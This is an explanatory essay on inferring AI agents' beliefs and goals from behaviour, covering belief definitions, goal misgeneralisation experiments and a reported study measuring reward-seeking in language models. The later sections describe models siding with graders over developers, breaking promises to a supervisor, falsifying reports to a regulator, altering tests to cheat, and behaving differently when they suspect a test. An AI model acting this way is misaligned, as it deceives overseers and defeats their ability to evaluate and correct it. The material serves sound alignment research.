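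Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt proved that if we already know what an agent wants, its responses to changes in its situation can reveal its picture of the world. In a simple version of Levine's example, an agent that wants to cure people chooses between treatment 0, whose success rate it has estimated for itself, and treatment 1, which cures everyone with a certain hidden condition and nobody else. We tell the agent what proportion of patients have the condition and gradually raise that figure. If the agent switches to treatment 1 when the figure passes 70 per cent, it is acting as though treatment 0 cures 70 per cent of patients. Under certain assumptions, enough tests of this kind can recover the whole causal model on which a perfectly successful agent acts. Levine notes that the theorem doesn't show whether the agent contains any representation of that model. Representationalists, unlike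 dispositionalists, would want to know that before crediting the agent with beliefs.

### Acting as though one had observed it

Francis Rhys Ward and colleagues defined belief in a similar spirit in 2023. Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023), in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, give the definition in two parts. An agent believes a proposition if:

- it acts as though it had observed that the proposition is true; and
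- it would have acted differently if it had observed that the proposition is false.

In their models, an observation is just an input to a decision, so the definition contains no mental terms. It also accounts for the agent's purposes without naming them, because it compares what the agent does with what the same agent would do after an observation. The second condition deals with Price's example of Vladivostok. If nothing a man does depends on the town's size, his behaviour can't show whether he believes it is large. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) calls such a belief "unidentifiable".

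Sahbane and colleagues illustrate the definition with a war game. A defender is strong with probability 0.9 and weak otherwise, and only the defender knows which. An attacker wants to attack only a weak defender, and before deciding, it sees whether the defender stands firm or retreats. A weak defender would rather retreat, but it cares more about not being attacked, so it stands firm, as a strong one does. The attacker holds back, as it would have if it had observed that the defender was strong. If it had observed that the defender was weak, it would have attacked. Under the definition, then, when the defender is weak, the attacker falsely believes that the defender is strong.

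The attacker is only 90 per cent sure of this, however, and the definition would give the same result at much lower levels of confidence. At a 30 per cent chance of rain, Mina takes her umbrella. She would also take it if she had learned that it was going to rain, and would leave it if she had learned that it wasn't, so judged by this choice alone, she "believes" that it will rain. But she refuses an even bet on rain, as she would if she had learned that the day would be dry. Her two choices together therefore differ from what she would do if she had learned either fact. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* describes the definition as replacing belief with "acceptance", which is a better word for what Mina shows by taking her umbrella.

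The same framework defines intention by asking what would make an action pointless. For example, a weak defender would retreat if the attacker were certain to hold back, so the defender's intention in standing firm is to prevent an attack. This test resembles asking what would make the cat leave the mousehole.

### Language agents

A language model is a neural network that produces text in response to text. In *AI Wellbeing*, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue that some systems built around language models, which they call language agents, already have beliefs and desires according to most theories of belief and desire. Their main example comes from Smallville, a simulated town that Joon Park and colleagues built in 2023. Each inhabitant has a written life story and a file of memories. A program repeatedly gives the important memories to a language model, which writes a plan for the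 day, and the inhabitant acts on the plan.

One inhabitant started with the goal of holding a Valentine's Day party. It invited others around town, asked what they would like to do at the party and included their suggestions in its plans. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini say that this behaviour fits Stalnaker's definition of desire. They identify the inhabitant's desire with a sentence in its file that describes it as wanting the party, and its beliefs with other sentences in the file.

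The inhabitant differs from Block's look-up robot, whose related actions could come from separate entries in a list, because one sentence about the party contributed to many conversations. If someone had deleted that sentence on the first day, the invitations would presumably never have gone out. Deleting it later might have changed little, because by then the file would also have contained the inhabitant's plans and memories of inviting people.

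Liberal dispositionalists can object that the inhabitant may feel nothing. If so, it would be at best a borderline believer on Schwitzgebel's account, and it would have no desires on a theory that defines desire as a disposition to feel pleasure. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini reply that a person could be moved by duty without pleasure, and that if intelligent aliens arrived, we could know that they had beliefs before we knew whether they were conscious. The Rudolfo example supports the second reply only partly, because a liberal dispositionalist counts dispositions to feel among Rudolfo's dispositions.

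Another objection is that purely behavioural theories make it too easy to count as having beliefs. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini accept that on Stalnaker's or Marcus's account, even a simple reinforcement learning agent could have beliefs, if it responded to changes around it in ways that promoted its goal. Someone who finds that absurd will not be persuaded by what these theories imply about Smallville. One successful party also shows only a little of what the inhabitant is disposed to do. It doesn't show, for example, whether the inhabitant would have found another venue if the first had closed.

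### Coins, cheese and coloured shapes

Experiments on goal misgeneralisation test what a trained system does when the goals that fitted its training require different actions. In the best-known early example, from 2022, Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to collect a coin in the video game CoinRun. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved it, the agent still ran competently to the right. Placing the coin elsewhere in 2 per cent of the training levels was enough to prevent this.

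In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) asked what happens when such revealing levels are rarer. In one of their games, a mouse is rewarded for reaching cheese that is usually in the top left corner of a maze. Suppose the cheese is somewhere else in one level out of a hundred, and the best possible score on each level is 1. A mouse that always heads for the corner scores at most 0.01 below the best possible average. If training can end with any behaviour whose average score is within 0.01 of the best, it may produce that mouse.

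Their remedy is to measure regret, the difference between the agent's score on a level and the best possible score there. An opponent picks the levels with the highest regret, and the agent trains on those. If the mouse ignores the cheese, the opponent will keep choosing levels where the cheese is not in the corner and the mouse may earn almost none of the possible score. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that an agent whose worst-case regret is close to the lowest achievable will pursue the intended goal almost as well as possible on any mixture of the available levels.

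Ordinary training on randomly chosen levels produced the wrong goal in this game until about 10 per cent of the levels were revealing, whereas all the regret-based methods succeeded when only 1 per cent were. The most advanced method, when it could calculate the best possible score exactly, worked in all three games even when only one level in 100,000 was revealing. When it had to estimate the best score from experience, it did worse than ordinary training in a more complicated game with keys and chests. The approach also assumes that the designers can reward the right behaviour on the revealing levels. That is easy in the cheese game, but the approach would not help the developers in Friedl and colleagues' example, where the engineer cannot see the flaw in the code.

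Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, tried to predict new behaviour from an agent's training history. They trained 108 agents to reach an object of a certain shape and colour, such as a red cross, in a maze, then trained most of them again with another object. The agents saw only one object at a time during training. Brown and Young then put two objects in each maze and recorded which one each agent reached first, using 276 pairs of objects and 100 mazes for each pair.

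The agents could have chosen erratically, since nothing in their training rewarded preferring one object to another. To test for consistency, Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent, so that the difference between two scores determined the odds of choosing one object over the other. On this model, if an agent prefers a red cross to a black ring at odds of 3 to 1, and the ring to a blue diamond at 2 to 1, it should prefer the cross to the diamond at 6 to 1. They fitted the scores to the choices between some pairs and used them to predict the choices between the rest. In about 90 per cent of cases, the scores correctly predicted which object the agent would choose more often.

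These preferences depended on the agents' whole training history. An agent that had learned to seek one object still tended to value its shape or colour after training on a different object. Shape usually mattered more than colour, as other researchers had found with the same kind of neural network. Brown and Young also built a simple model of how such preferences develop. They fitted it only to agents with one stage of training, and it predicted the preferences of agents with two.

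This is some evidence that training methods tend to produce some goals rather than others that fit the training equally well, and that researchers can learn which. But the prediction relies on having watched many similar agents in the new conditions, and the experiments used one training method, one type of network and one kind of maze. Nobody yet knows whether such a model would work for a system with more complicated goals than reaching a red cross.

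### Siding with the grader

Developers train language models partly by reinforcement learning, with an automated grader that scores their answers. A model might learn to do what the developers want, or to do whatever it thinks the grader will reward. These two kinds of model behave the same way as long as the grader rewards what the developers want. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at OpenAI and Apollo Research (2026) distinguished them by changing what models believed about their graders.

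The researchers trained the model further on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles, company memos and academic papers, all written as if a certain claim about what the grader wanted were true. They did not put the claim in the model's instructions because a capable model may disbelieve such a statement or recognise it as a test. The documents described what various people and systems preferred but never showed an AI system complying, so the model could not simply imitate an example.

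Teaching a model one preference at a time did not work. If documents say that the grader rewards a certain coding style and the model starts to use it, it may be doing so only because it inferred that users like the style too. In a preliminary experiment, a model that had learned to please OpenAI's leadership read that European law required a certain coding style. It adopted the style because it inferred that the leadership must support the law.

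Højmark and colleagues therefore set two parties against each other and trained two copies of each model. One copy learned that the grader preferred one style and users preferred the opposite, and the other copy learned the reverse. The measure is the difference between the copies:

gap = how often the first copy uses the grader's style − how often the second copy uses that *same* style

If the model cares only about the style itself, both copies should write alike and the gap should be about zero. The gap is positive if the model follows the grader and negative if it follows users. Any effect the documents have on both copies equally, such as making the model think about style more often, cancels out.

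They applied this to four versions of o3, a 2025 OpenAI model, saved at different points in reinforcement learning and before any safety training. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the gap in favour of the grader grew as training went on, whether the other party was users, OpenAI's leadership or European law. When the documents set two of these other parties against each other, the gap changed much less, so greater responsiveness to documents about authority doesn't fully explain the growth. On some tasks, though, the growth was small or uncertain.

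The most striking experiment concerned honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but it could finish its task only by using it. One copy had learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task at all costs while OpenAI's leadership demanded honesty, and the other had learned the reverse. The table gives how often each broke its promise, in about 300 trials:

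| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

A model that valued honesty for its own sake would have kept its promise in both columns, and one that cared only about finishing would have broken it in both. One loyal to the leadership would have broken it more often in the second column. The late version did none of these. The same pattern appeared in a second test, where the model could avoid bad consequences by falsifying reports to a regulator.

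The experiment tests, roughly, whether the model would do what its grader wanted if it believed that its grader and its developers wanted opposite things. Chisholm and Geach would point out that the if-clause mentions a belief. That would be a fault in a definition meant to reduce goals to behaviour, but it isn't one here, because the experiment is meant only to identify the model's goals, given its beliefs. The test does require that the documents changed the belief and nothing else. Training a model on millions of words could also change its goals, and the test would then work like a fink, creating the disposition it was meant to detect.

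To check the method on models whose loyalties they knew, Højmark and colleagues trained three copies of another OpenAI model, gpt-oss-120b, one to please users, one to please the grader and one to please the leadership. On short programming tasks, the method identified the right party every time. On three other sets of tasks, it wrongly suggested that the model trained to please users slightly preferred the grader. The researchers say this happened because the training was weak and the original model already leaned towards the grader. That is plausible, but it is a reason to trust the method more for comparing versions of a model than for identifying what any one version wants most.

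A further check used models that Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had trained separately. These models had learned to cheat on programming tasks by altering the tests used to mark their work. The average gap in favour of the grader rose from 33 points in the original gpt-oss-120b to 86 in the cheating version, and from 2 points to 15 for Kimi K2.5. Redwood had already noticed that Kimi K2.5 had learned to cheat less thoroughly.

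The evidence of growth over training comes from a single training run, and most of the tasks were short. The method also does not show why a model sides with the grader. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account of the work, notes that a model might value the grader's approval for its own sake, or might want it to protect some other goal, for instance by avoiding changes to itself. Either kind of model would please the grader while it was watching. The two might behave very differently if no grader were present or if its verdict no longer had consequences, but the experiment did not create those conditions.

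### When a model thinks it is being tested

Invented documents were used because models can recognise tests and change their behaviour accordingly. Højmark and colleagues give examples in which the model's instructions described the conflicting preferences. One model reasoned that it should do what users wanted because graders would reward that. Another decided that the grader's stated preference was a trap and followed the preference of OpenAI's leadership. GPT-5.5, a newer OpenAI model, also treated the conflict as a test and wrote code in the users' style. The researchers picked out these examples, so the examples show that this happens but not how often.

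Suppose a model follows users whenever it suspects a test and otherwise follows the grader. We could describe it in at least three ways. The suspicion might remove its disposition to follow the grader, as a fink would. It might leave the disposition in place but stop it from showing, as a mask would. Or the model might have wanted approval all along, and follow users during tests because it thinks the testers approve of that. On the last description, nothing has interfered with its goal, and if we were testing for loyalty to users, the model would be a mimic, since it does what a loyal model would do without being loyal.

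We can test the last description by changing what the model believes about the testers. A model that wants approval will follow the grader if it suspects a test but thinks the testers want it to follow the grader. If suspicion merely removed or masked the model's disposition to follow the grader, changing its belief about the testers should make no difference. The first model's reasoning fits the goal of approval, if that reasoning really produced its choice.

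Telling a fink from a mask is harder, because both would produce the same behaviour in every such test. On Lewis's definition, they differ in whether the inner basis of the disposition survives the model's suspicion, so we would have to look inside the model to tell them apart. Choi would say that interference from inside the model removes the disposition in either case. The distinction may matter less to a developer than the fact that all three descriptions predict the same behaviour when the model suspects nothing.

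A model's written reasoning is incomplete evidence of what it suspects. Højmark and colleagues cite an Anthropic report on its model Claude Opus 4.8, in which a monitor of the network's internal activity found signs of awareness of a grader in about 5 per cent of training episodes, even when neither the task nor the model's written reasoning mentioned grading. A model that behaves well in a test may therefore still be responding to the test, even if it writes nothing about being tested.

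### Whether goals are there to be measured

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, deny that any such test measures an objective property of a system. They mainly criticise a measure that Matt MacDermott and colleagues proposed in 2024. By this measure, a system is directed towards a goal to the extent that we can predict its behaviour well by assuming it pursues that goal as well as possible.

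One of their counterexamples is a mouse searching a maze that contains no cheese. Every route is equally good for getting cheese, so the measure scores both a determined search and aimless wandering at zero. This is Scheffler's problem of the missing goal again. Kenton and colleagues' approach suggests solving it by putting cheese in the maze and letting the mouse learn that it is there. A mouse that had been searching for cheese would go to it.

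Rajcic and Søgaard's more serious objection is that we can always describe a goal more finely. Does the mouse want this piece of cheese, or any cheese? Would it still come if it could eat the cheese only tomorrow, or if the cheese were mozzarella? They think we cannot settle such questions in general, and that we are therefore measuring how well a system fits the framework we have chosen. But each question has an answer that an experimenter could look for, just as we could find out which kinds of milk Millie would drink. The difficulty shows that "it wants cheese" is an incomplete description, but there may still be a goal to describe.

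Their case is stronger for choices that experiments do not settle. For Kenton and colleagues, whether a thermostat is an agent depends on whether we count its designers as part of the system. Højmark and colleagues can say that a model prefers its grader to the three other parties they tried, but a party they did not include might influence it more. An observer's choice of framework determines which comparisons to make, but not their results. The late version of o3 would have broken its promise just as often under any description of its goal.

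Rajcic and Søgaard also argue that researchers cannot find goals by looking inside a system. They trained up to 1,000 small neural networks, each on one of two artificial tasks that involved sorting points into two groups. They trained another program to predict a network's task from its weights, which are the numbers that training adjusts. The program did no better than chance. They conclude that networks do not encode goals directly, because many different settings of the weights can serve the same goal.

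A network that sorts points has no goal in most of the senses philosophers have defended, since it doesn't act on anything or correct its course. Its weights also completely determine how it sorts. If networks trained on the two tasks sorted some points differently, their weights contained that information, and running the networks on those points would have revealed it. The experiment supports only the much narrower conclusion that this program failed to extract the information from up to 1,000 examples.

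Researchers who look for goals in large models usually examine the network's activity while it works, rather than its weights. According to Højmark and colleagues, Anthropic found that its model Claude Fable 5 represents environments differently depending on how easily they can be exploited for reward. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed the model's representation of the grader, the model's behaviour changed and it earned less reward in training. The representation therefore affects what the model does, but having it is not the same as having a goal of pleasing the grader.
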